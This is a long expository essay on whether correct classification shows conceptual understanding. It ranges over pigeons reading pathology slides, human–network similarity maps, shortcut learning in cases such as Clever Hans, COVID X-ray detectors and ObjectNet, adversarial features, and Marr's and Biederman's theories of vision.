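Pigeons make it harder to treat correct sorting of new examples as proof of having a concept. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, taught pigeons to tell malignant breast tissue from benign tissue. Each bird pecked at a picture of a stained tissue slice on a touchscreen, then chose between a blue and a yellow button, one for benign and one for malignant. A correct choice earned a food pellet. Four birds started with 24 pictures each and did 144 trials a day. Their accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 85% in 15 days.

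The birds could have done this from memory, since pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures. The researchers therefore mixed in 24 pictures that the birds had never seen, and rewarded either choice on these so that the birds could not learn the answers during the test. The birds got 85% of the new pictures right and 87% of the familiar ones. Four other birds trained on versions in a single purple hue with the brightness evened out. They learnt their training pictures just as well but scored only about 70% on new ones, so colour and brightness had helped the first group but were not essential.

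Transfer was weaker on mammograms (breast X-rays). Birds that had learnt to spot tiny calcium deposits, a possible sign of cancer, averaged 84% on familiar pictures and 72% on new ones over the last four days of testing. Transfer failed altogether when the birds had to tell malignant lumps from benign ones. After 80 days, two birds had reached about 80% on the training pictures and two about 60%. On new lumps, the four birds averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four days, so they had memorised the training pictures. Radiologists managed about 80% on these lumps, so the task is hard but possible. However, each bird had only 20 lumps to learn from, far fewer than a radiologist sees in training.

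Levenson and colleagues also pooled the votes of four birds on the tissue slides and got a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The best single bird scored 0.85. The birds had already trained on all of those pictures, so the pooled score is weak evidence of how well they would do on new cases.

On the tissue slides, the birds clearly had a percept that extended beyond the examples they had learnt, but it was less stable when the format changed. When the researchers compressed familiar pictures to a fifteenth of their file size, accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, and at a twenty-seventh it fell to 73%. After 15 more days of training, accuracy recovered to 90% or more. People also have to get used to compressed images, so birds and pathologists may differ here only in degree.

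The pathologist and the pigeon differ more sharply in what they can infer. A pathologist who calls a slide malignant expects that the growth may spread, and knows that a lump on a mammogram and a sheet of crowded cells on a slide can be the same disease even though they look nothing alike. For the pigeon, a malignant slide means that one of the buttons brings food. An experiment with two buttons could not have detected any further understanding, but there is little reason to suspect it, since nothing in the birds' lives connected the pictures with illness. An image classifier with a thousand labels has more options than the pigeon, but its labels lead to no further conclusions either.

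### The odd-one-out method

Psychologists can study how people organise objects without asking them to name anything, by showing them three objects and asking which is least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing any pair. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), "tomato" may be paired with "milk" if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk and wine are the more likely pair.

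Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. These make about 1.06 billion possible trios. Researchers collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people online, or 0.44% of the total, and used a statistical model to fill in the rest. The model gives each object i a list of numbers, xᵢ, none of them negative and most close to zero. The similarity of two objects comes from multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up:

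sᵢⱼ = Σ_d xᵢ(d) × xⱼ(d)

The predicted probability that people will pair i with j and reject k is

p = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ) + e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ))

A computer adjusts the lists of numbers until these probabilities fit the choices. In an invented example with two dimensions, "food" and "drink", tomato is (1, 0), milk and wine are both (1, 2), and table is (0, 0). When table is the third object, the probability of pairing tomato with milk is 58%. When wine replaces table, that probability drops to 2%, although the numbers for tomato and milk have not changed.

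Sixty-six such dimensions are enough to map people's choices. Most are easy to name from the objects that score high on them, such as animals, food or red things. Guessing would predict one third of individual choices, and even a perfect map would predict only about two thirds, because people often disagree.

Researchers can give a model that answers in words the same odd-one-out question. With other networks, they take the numbers the network computes just before its answer and use them to calculate how similar each pair of objects is. They then treat the object outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. This choice comes from the researchers' calculation, and the network itself may never use similarity in that way.

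### What the maps of networks contain

A vision network that names objects more accurately does not necessarily represent them more as people do. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's size and design made essentially no difference to its agreement with people's choices. The training data and the training task mattered much more. A linear adjustment to a network's representations also improved the agreement substantially, so the network already held much of the relevant information but weighted it wrongly.

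An overall similarity score also doesn't show which properties the similarities are based on. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared human odd-one-out choices with 20 million from VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It reduced the network's choices to 70 dimensions and the human choices to 68. The two resulting sets of similarities had a moderate correlation of 0.55. Raters who did not know where a dimension came from then judged whether its highest-scoring images shared a meaning, an appearance or both. The human dimensions mostly reflected meaning, while the network's mostly reflected appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency as VGG-16.

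One of VGG-16's dimensions looked like "animal", but it gave low values to some pictures of animals and high values to cages and wire mesh. Standard tools for visualising what a network responds to had made such dimensions look coherent, and only the direct comparison with people exposed the difference. Mahner and colleagues also found many trios for which the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions. This is strong evidence that giving the same answers as people does not establish that a network has the same grounds for them. It is weaker evidence that the network *recognises* objects in a way unlike people do, because, as the paper acknowledges, people judging similarity may draw on knowledge that they don't need for quick recognition.

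Models trained on language differ from people in the opposite direction. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, published in the same journal in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 was given a name and description of every object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 was given photographs. A simple procedure then sorted 1,112 objects into 18 categories, such as food and vehicles, using either a model's map or the human one. It was right for 83% of objects with ChatGPT's map, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with the human one, against about 10% by chance. The models had more dimensions for meaning than people did and made finer divisions, with separate dimensions for vegetables and headwear, but they had none for red, white or black.

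The paper's best-known figure is that all three maps shared 38 of 66 dimensions. The paper counts two dimensions as shared if they correlate above 0.2, and at that level one accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart. ChatGPT also received definitions from dictionaries and Wikipedia, whose writers had already sorted the objects into kinds. The results support a broad similarity in how the models and people group everyday things. They don't show that one model uses the same representation for a word and a picture, because one model received the words and another received the pictures.

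Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, partly revise the earlier view that networks rely on appearance. They extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision networks and measured how often each dimension appeared in the other networks. Online raters judged 80% of the most widely shared dimensions to reflect meaning, alone or mixed with appearance, but could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones. Networks with more shared dimensions also predicted people's similarity judgements better. But the dimensions specific to one network contributed as much to that network's own similarities as the shared ones did, so the networks' representations include much that people would not recognise as well as a meaningful core.

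More recent models generally do better, though unevenly. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 500 trios from THINGS and scored them against people's most common choice. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored 50%, the highest of the 15 vision-only readouts. Ten of 23 commercial models, a group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, beat it. Seven small open models did no better than if they had always chosen the same position. In a separate task, 34 of the 45 models named black silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of these matched people's pattern of errors as closely as people match one another's.

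Agreement with people also depends on how a model is asked. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, gave trios to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The models agreed with people 37% to 41% of the time when they had to answer at once and 52% to 55% when they reasoned first. The largest version was the worst at answering at once and the best after reasoning, so there is no single figure for how human-like its map is. The researchers then trained the models on written reasons for the human choices, which raised agreement to 56% or 57%, against a ceiling of 69%. For the largest model, the gain over ordinary reasoning was less than a percentage point. No participant gave those reasons. A statistical analysis picked the most influential dimension, and a language model turned it into prose. It is therefore doubtful that the models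 learn why people choose as they do, as the researchers claim.

### Realigning vision models

Google DeepMind's study, published in *Nature* in November 2025, tested whether making a network represent things more as people do also improves its performance on other tasks. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give an example of how people and models differ. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on features such as background colour and texture.

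Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) set out the remedy in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. A large network retrained on the THINGS photographs would overfit because there are too few of them, so the team first fitted a small linear layer on top of one strong network until its choices resembled people's. This "teacher" then made millions of odd-one-out choices on ImageNet photographs, and the team trained other networks to reproduce the similarities it computed between photographs. To test these networks, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of abstraction. Some trios mixed broad categories, some stayed within one category, and some had two members of one category and one outsider.

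| Kind of trio | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks can exceed the human figure because the comparison is with the majority's choice, which an individual person often misses.

The 36% is for ViT-B, an image classifier, and is barely above chance. Classifiers like it separated categories well, which is close to what they were trained to do, but showed almost no human-like order among broad categories. In ViT-B's map, lizards were near some plants and fruits with similar colours or backgrounds. This is direct evidence that naming animals correctly does not show that a model has a concept of "animal".

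Realignment moved the lizards closer to other animals. It also improved how well networks learnt new categories from a single labelled picture each in 32 of 40 comparisons, and raised accuracy on photographs chosen to fool networks by up to 9.5 percentage points. A more human map is therefore useful, at least for networks that start with a poor one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model, scored about as well as the better vision networks did before realignment.

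### From a similarity map to a concept

These findings count against Constantin's fourth step. The 162 networks had many different designs and training tasks, and nobody specified which dimensions they should share. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models trained only to predict text also develop a common structure for concepts that is stable across contexts and predicts people's judgements. Research on the internals of language models has found concept-like features as well. Constantin's doubt is more plausible for classifiers, which needed millions of human judgements to organise their broad categories. But even for classifiers, the researchers supplied only examples of how people judge similarity, without a theory of what a concept is.

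Like a concept, a good map lets a system extend what it learns about one thing to its neighbours, which is probably why realigned networks needed fewer examples. But similarity is an unreliable basis for concepts, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reviews the older objections. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that things can be alike in any number of ways. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A, which no distance on a map can reproduce. Robert Nosofsky showed that maps can fit human judgements well if the dimensions get different weights in different contexts, but something outside the map then has to choose the weights.

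Inference raises a bigger problem, because neighbours on a similarity map can differ in the respect that matters. A wax apple looks like an apple but is no good to eat. Iron-deficiency anaemia and thalassaemia, an inherited disorder, both produce small, pale red cells, so a map of slides by appearance would put them side by side. Iron tablets cure iron-deficiency anaemia but do not correct thalassaemia, and a doctor with both concepts knows this even if the slides look the same. Adding a dimension for "responds to iron" would separate the two disorders, but someone would first have to know that it mattered, and why. Present-day language models can explain the difference in words, but odd-one-out choices cannot show whether those explanations and the models' similarity judgements come from the same representation.

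## Right answers from the wrong cues

A network with no concept of a cow can still label photographs of cows correctly if something else in the pictures gives the answer away. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training and test data but is not what the task is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term its present use in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they separate shortcuts from other rules by where each rule works:

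| Rule | Training items | New items, same source | Items from a changed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

An in-distribution test catches overfitting, where a network has learnt accidents of its particular training items. The same test gives a shortcut full marks.

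Geirhos and colleagues show this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. A simple three-layer network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When stars and moons could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, so it had learnt to use position rather than shape.

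### Why training finds shortcuts

Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of cows and camels. In 95% of the photographs, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, and in the rest the backgrounds are reversed. One model classifies the animals using only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and makes some mistakes because some animals are far away or partly hidden. A tester then edits the photographs to put every animal that stood on grass on sand, and vice versa.

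| Test | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95% | 93% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 5% | 93% |

A model that relies on the wrong cues can score higher on an ordinary test than one that relies on the right cues. Training also tends to favor the higher-scoring model, because the loss depends only on how well the outputs match the labels.

A model that can use both cues doesn't necessarily do better than one that uses only the background. If the two cues go wrong independently, they disagree in 11.3% of the photographs, with the background right in 6.65% of all photographs and the shape right in 4.65%. So if each cue gives only a plain "cow" or "camel", even a perfect learner would do best to follow the background whenever they disagree, which amounts to ignoring shape.

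Real networks get evidence of varying strength and usually mix their cues, but Geirhos and colleagues describe several things that push them towards simpler cues. The usual training procedure favours simple functions, and the most common loss does little to drive further learning once an easy predictor works. The network's design also affects which cues it can use. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not have used the position of the stars. More data often doesn't help, since a million extra photographs of cows would mostly show cows on grass.

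The background model gets every one of the unusual 5% of photographs wrong. A tester who scored those photographs separately would notice this, but one who looked only at the average on the ordinary test could miss it. With stars and moons the correlation was perfect, so the test had no exceptions to score separately.

The example is invented, but networks do make these mistakes. They misclassify a cow on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They may also use an object's texture as a shortcut. The early language model BERT relied on cue words such as "not" in a task where it seemed to have learnt to pick out the right line of argument. Its accuracy fell to chance once researchers removed the superficial correlations from the data.

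### Clever Hans

The first such case to be carefully exposed was that of Hans, a horse in Berlin who became famous in 1904 for solving arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his foot. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, was an obvious person to suspect of signalling, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks, and many people took this to mean that Hans could think. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who sat on the commission, later explained that it had only investigated whether anyone was signalling on purpose.

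That autumn, Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that solved the puzzle. Most of them, as Skeptical Inquirer (2013) explains, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of one experiment. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Since neither man had heard the other's number, only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers.

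In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes using large blinders to show that the horse needed to see the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. An earlier test with small blinders had nearly given the wrong result, because Hans strained to look round them and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as unseen. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing anyone, which would have suggested that he didn't need to see the questioner.

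Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were making these movements. In ordinary demonstrations the questioner knew the answer, so the cue was there nearly every time, just as grass is in most photos of cows. Observers with stopwatches found that the jerk generally came before the horse's reaction, by about 0.45 seconds on average. Anyone who knew the signs could make Hans tap any number they liked.

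Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its results, a rule they adapted from a maxim of the psychologist Lloyd Morgan. The word "adequately" is important because the mere possibility of a shortcut proves little. The commission's critics could have suggested dozens. Pfungst's explanation was convincing because the answers went wrong when he removed the cue, and he could control them by supplying it.

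### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated how the networks did this. Research groups usually share instructions for building a model rather than the model itself. The team therefore built a network typical of dozens of studies, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

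The team trained its network on the kind of data earlier groups had used. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. A network could therefore label every image correctly by recognising its source. The team also tried a collection from the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts, although the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several.

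They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive X-ray a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues report these averages:

| Training collection | New images, same collection | Images from the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

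The networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

The team tested several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning irrelevant details, did no better on the other collection. The published images might also have shown more obvious disease, since authors choose clear cases for their figures. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

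To find the cues, the researchers mapped the regions of each image that most affected the network's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the edges of the image, arrows someone had drawn on it, or the marker that shows which side of the body is which. The style of this marker differed between the sources. The team then swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The estimate for the positive X-ray fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, so the network had other cues as well. The test used one pair of images, but it shows that changing the cue changed the answer, as it did with Pfungst's head movements.

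Testing at another hospital is the usual safeguard against shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that it can fail. Even at new hospitals, networks can tell from an X-ray what sex the patient is and whether the beam entered from the front or the back. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, the test will not expose a network that relies on it. The team concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but the experiments do not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts of this kind. The networks could also have learnt real signs. When the team trained another system to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the lungs in the way a radiologist would expect, as well as the markers.

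### ObjectNet

The X-ray shortcuts came from the way researchers had combined their data. In everyday photographs, photographers' habits are enough to create shortcuts, because people photograph chairs upright and kettles in kitchens. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) describe a test set that avoids these habits in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph household objects at home. A program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 orientations, and an animated box on the phone's screen showed how to hold the object. To avoid influencing which chair or teapot the workers chose, the project showed them almost no example pictures. It collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 people and kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object. Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* gives a kettle in a bathroom and an upside-down chair as examples of what such a test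 should include.

Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, were tested on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet and ImageNet share. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right, while seven people averaged about 95% in a preliminary check. The drop is much larger than the 11% to 14% that Recht and colleagues found with their rebuilt ImageNet test. This is what one would expect if shortcuts were responsible, because ObjectNet changed the way objects were photographed, whereas the rebuilt test used new photographs of the usual kind. These results apply to networks trained only on ImageNet, not to the vision-language models of 2026.

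Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, told Axios that the field had been "overfitting on ImageNet". This is not overfitting as Geirhos and colleagues use the term, because the networks did well on ImageNet photographs they had never seen.

It is less clear how much each habit contributed. Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms from best to worst separately for each kind of object, averaged the rankings, and found a gap of 15 points between the best and worst. The same method gave gaps of 20 points for orientation and 15 for camera angle. But ranking this way creates a gap even where there is no real difference, and with about 40 photographs per object and room, chance alone would produce one of more than ten points. The figures therefore don't establish that the background in particular misled the networks.

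Retraining gives better evidence that the difficulty extended beyond the model's last layer. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures of each kind of object raised accuracy from 29% to 39%. On eleven other datasets, the same number of examples had typically added about 37 points. Even 64 pictures of each kind raised accuracy only to 50%. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so these small gains suggest that the features they had learnt from ImageNet were a poor basis for recognising the objects in unusual positions.

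*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that the networks had trained on pictures of single objects, while ObjectNet's pictures showed whole scenes. Part of the drop may therefore come from having to find the object first. This objection is fair, though Barbu and colleagues note that most objects were near the centre of the picture with little in front of them.

### Correct grids with unintended rules

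Current models answer in words, so researchers can also ask them which rule they followed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes such an experiment in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The experiment used puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 87.5% on one set of ARC puzzles.

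Mitchell's group gave o3, two other reasoning models and a group of people a simpler set of puzzles called ConceptARC, each based on a basic concept such as inside and outside. Each solver had to produce the grid and state the rule. When the grid was correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time for the models and about 90% for people. The models' other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the concept. An ordinary benchmark would have given full credit for all of these correct grids. The models received the colours as digits, with blue as 1 and red as 2, which may have let them find numerical patterns that someone looking at colours would never consider.

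A stated rule is only indirect evidence of the rule that produced the grid. A model could apply the right rule and describe it badly, and people did not always state the intended rule either. The 70% also may not hold for the much stronger models that have appeared since. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) still count shortcuts among the failures that benchmarks miss, though their main example is the X-ray study.

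### When an unfamiliar cue is real evidence

Calling grass the wrong cue assumes that somebody knows the right one. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on the observer, and that in medicine people may want a machine to improve on human judgement. It would be a discovery, for example, if a network diagnosed a disease from a faint pattern in the lungs that no radiologist had noticed.

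The best-known evidence that networks use such patterns comes from adversarial examples. These are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to see, so that a network mislabels them. Many researchers had treated them as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they exploit patterns which really do predict the label. Take a task with two classes, and let the label y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f turns an image x into a number. It is useful if, on average, it agrees with the label:

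E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if a tiny change to an image can cancel or reverse it. The shape of an ear is robust, because a change too small to see can't remove it. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

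Their main experiment trains a network on pictures whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a training picture of a dog and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network calls the picture a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

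On CIFAR-10, the new network got 63.3% right when the researchers picked the false classes at random. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. In a harder version, the researchers used a fixed scheme that, for instance, relabelled every dog as a cat. A network that learnt what dogs look like from this set would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have got much of its accuracy from patterns that people cannot see, even though visible shapes predicted its training labels perfectly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the network scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed scheme.

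The experiment shows that these patterns are more than noise in a particular set of training pictures. It doesn't show that they belong to cats and dogs, because the test photographs came from the same source as the originals, so a shortcut would work on them too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that respond to small, seemingly meaningless patterns tied to visible features of the object from those that respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to those visible features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss useful patterns simply because their eyesight is not acute enough or because they cannot take in detail spread across a whole image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes Ilyas and colleagues' interpretation altogether.

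To judge whether relying on a cue is a mistake, it is therefore more informative to ask what happens to the cue when circumstances change than whether people use it. A cow that walks onto a beach leaves the grass behind but keeps the fine pattern of its hide, whether or not anyone can see it. Changes that the virus causes in the lungs can appear at any hospital, while the style of a marker depends on who took the X-ray.

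A pattern that someone can reverse without visibly changing the image may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but relying on it is dangerous when someone could gain by fooling the network. Ilyas and colleagues add that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

Even a cue that is predictive everywhere can be wrong for the task. Suppose COVID-19 were more common among men at every hospital. A network could then diagnose it better than chance at any of them by recognising the patient's sex from the X-ray. But the doctor already knows the patient's sex, so if she treated the network's diagnosis as independent evidence about the lungs, she would be counting the same fact twice.

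## The stages of human vision and whether networks skip them

A network can use a cue that really belongs to an object, such as the pattern of a cow's hide, and still reach the name by a much shorter route than a person does. On the usual account of human vision, a person sees the cow's edges and surfaces, divides it into parts such as head and legs, and registers how the parts fit together. A network that went straight from patches of hide to the word "cow" would skip all of this. One argument holds that such a network understands less of what is in the picture, however often it gets the name right:

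1. People recognise objects by way of edges, surfaces, parts and the arrangement of the parts.
2. Training a network on labelled pictures does not require it to represent any of these.
3. Experiments show that networks lack them.
4. The same stages let a person grasp an object, count its parts or imagine it from another side, so a system without them understands less.

### Marr's sketches and Biederman's parts

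The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of the stages. *Representing Visual Information* (Marr, 1977) divides the analysis of an image into three representations, each making explicit something that was only implicit before. The primal sketch records where brightness changes, as short edges, lines and blobs, and how neighbouring ones line up. The 2½-D sketch records how far away each visible surface is, which way it faces and where depth changes abruptly. It describes surfaces only as seen from the viewer's position. The 3-D model describes an object's shape relative to the object itself, so the description of a mug stays the same when the viewer walks round the table.

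The psychologist Irving Biederman described the later stages in more detail in *Recognition-by-Components* (1987). He proposed that the visual system first extracts a kind of line drawing, then looks for properties of the lines that rarely arise by accident of viewpoint. For example, a straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, though its apparent length changes as the viewer moves. The system also divides the object at its deep concavities, such as where a handle joins a cup, and matches each piece to one of about 36 simple volumes that Biederman called geons, including blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones.

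The arrangement matters as much as the parts. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc on top makes a pail. Biederman compared this to speech, where about 44 sounds make up every English word. Colour and texture usually play a secondary role, though he made exceptions for things like hairbrushes and suggested that people identify sand and water mainly by their surfaces.

### The test of 1996

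Several successful face-recognition programs of the 1990s had only two layers. A grid of filters measured local patterns of light and dark, and the program matched the filter values directly to stored faces. Fiser, Biederman and Cooper (1996), in *To what extent can matching algorithms based on direct outputs of spatial filters…*, tested an efficient version of this design on pictures of objects from earlier psychology experiments with people. The program's overall accuracy was quite high, but its results were qualitatively different from people's. They concluded that, except for faces, any model that maps filter values directly onto objects would probably differ from people in the same way, and that human object recognition may need something in between, such as edges, axes or parts.

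This is already most of the four-premise argument, including the important step of looking past the total score. But the 1996 model could not contain intermediate stages. A modern network has dozens of layers between the pixels and the label, so researchers can't tell from its design whether it skips the stages. They have to find out what those layers came to represent.

### How far people depend on the stages

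*Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) describes an experiment that Biederman ran with Moshe Bar and that provides good evidence for geons. People saw two unfamiliar two-part objects in turn and said whether they were the same. Some pairs differed in a property that survives a change of viewpoint, such as whether a cylinder was straight or curved. Others differed only in a measurement, such as the cylinder's length. The researchers chose differences that were equally easy to spot from a fixed viewpoint. When they turned the second object by an average of 57°, error rates rose by 2% for the first kind of difference and by 44% for the second.

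Biederman's opponents held that people store several views of an object and compare each new picture with them. People do often take slightly longer to recognise a rotated object, which Biederman attributed partly to flaws in the experiments. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) write in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that theorists agree that people process shape in a hierarchy but still dispute how much structure the higher levels contain.

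In a 1973 lecture that strongly influenced Marr, the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described patients with damage to the right parietal lobe who could name a water pail seen from the side but denied that it could be a pail when they saw it from above. Patients with damage on the left often could not name the object or say what it was for, but they could convey that they had perceived its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use and purpose. The patients with right-sided damage also cast doubt on premise 1. They still recognised objects from ordinary angles, so a person may be able to name a familiar view without a full 3-D model.

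Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what human vision can produce than as a claim about what must happen before a person can name a pail.

### What labels require

The clearest support for premise 2 comes from BagNets, networks that examine a photograph only in small squares and add up the evidence from them, ignoring where each square lies in the picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet using squares of 9×9 pixels had the right ImageNet label among its five guesses 70.0% of the time. With squares of 33×33 pixels, the figure was 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, an ordinary network of similar design. A 9×9 square is a tiny fraction of the picture, so most of ImageNet's labels can be predicted without information about how an object's parts fit together.

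Some tasks that seem to require perceiving a whole shape can be solved from small parts of the picture. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made pictures that each contained some loose lines and one large outline, either closed or open, of three to nine straight lines. People identified the closed outline 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 retrained on the task scored 99.95%. A BagNet, which processes the picture in separate 33×33-pixel squares, got close to 90% by detecting short lines with a free end, which appeared only in open outlines. The ResNet-50 therefore may not have followed the outline all the way round.

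The ResNet-50 performed well on curved outlines and on pictures with extra lines. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, whereas people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. It must have used a different cue from the BagNet, since it succeeded on pictures where short loose lines made the BagNet fail. The network had not simply learnt to detect whether an outline is closed, and what it had learnt remains unclear.

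Premise 2 is therefore true, but it establishes only that the stages are optional. A language model may likewise get a sum right with or without the intermediate steps. The argument needs premise 3 to show that networks trained on labels actually lack the stages.

### A cat with elephant skin

The most influential evidence for premise 3 is the cue-conflict test in the 2018 paper. Geirhos and colleagues took 160 pictures of objects in 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet labelled the same images. The researchers ignored answers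 that matched neither object and computed

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For people it was 95.9%. For the networks it was 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

The team then trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. The new network's shape bias was 81%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures, not the network's design. Training on both the repainted and original photographs, then further on the originals alone, raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 76.7%. Others have tried training that imitates the vision of infants.

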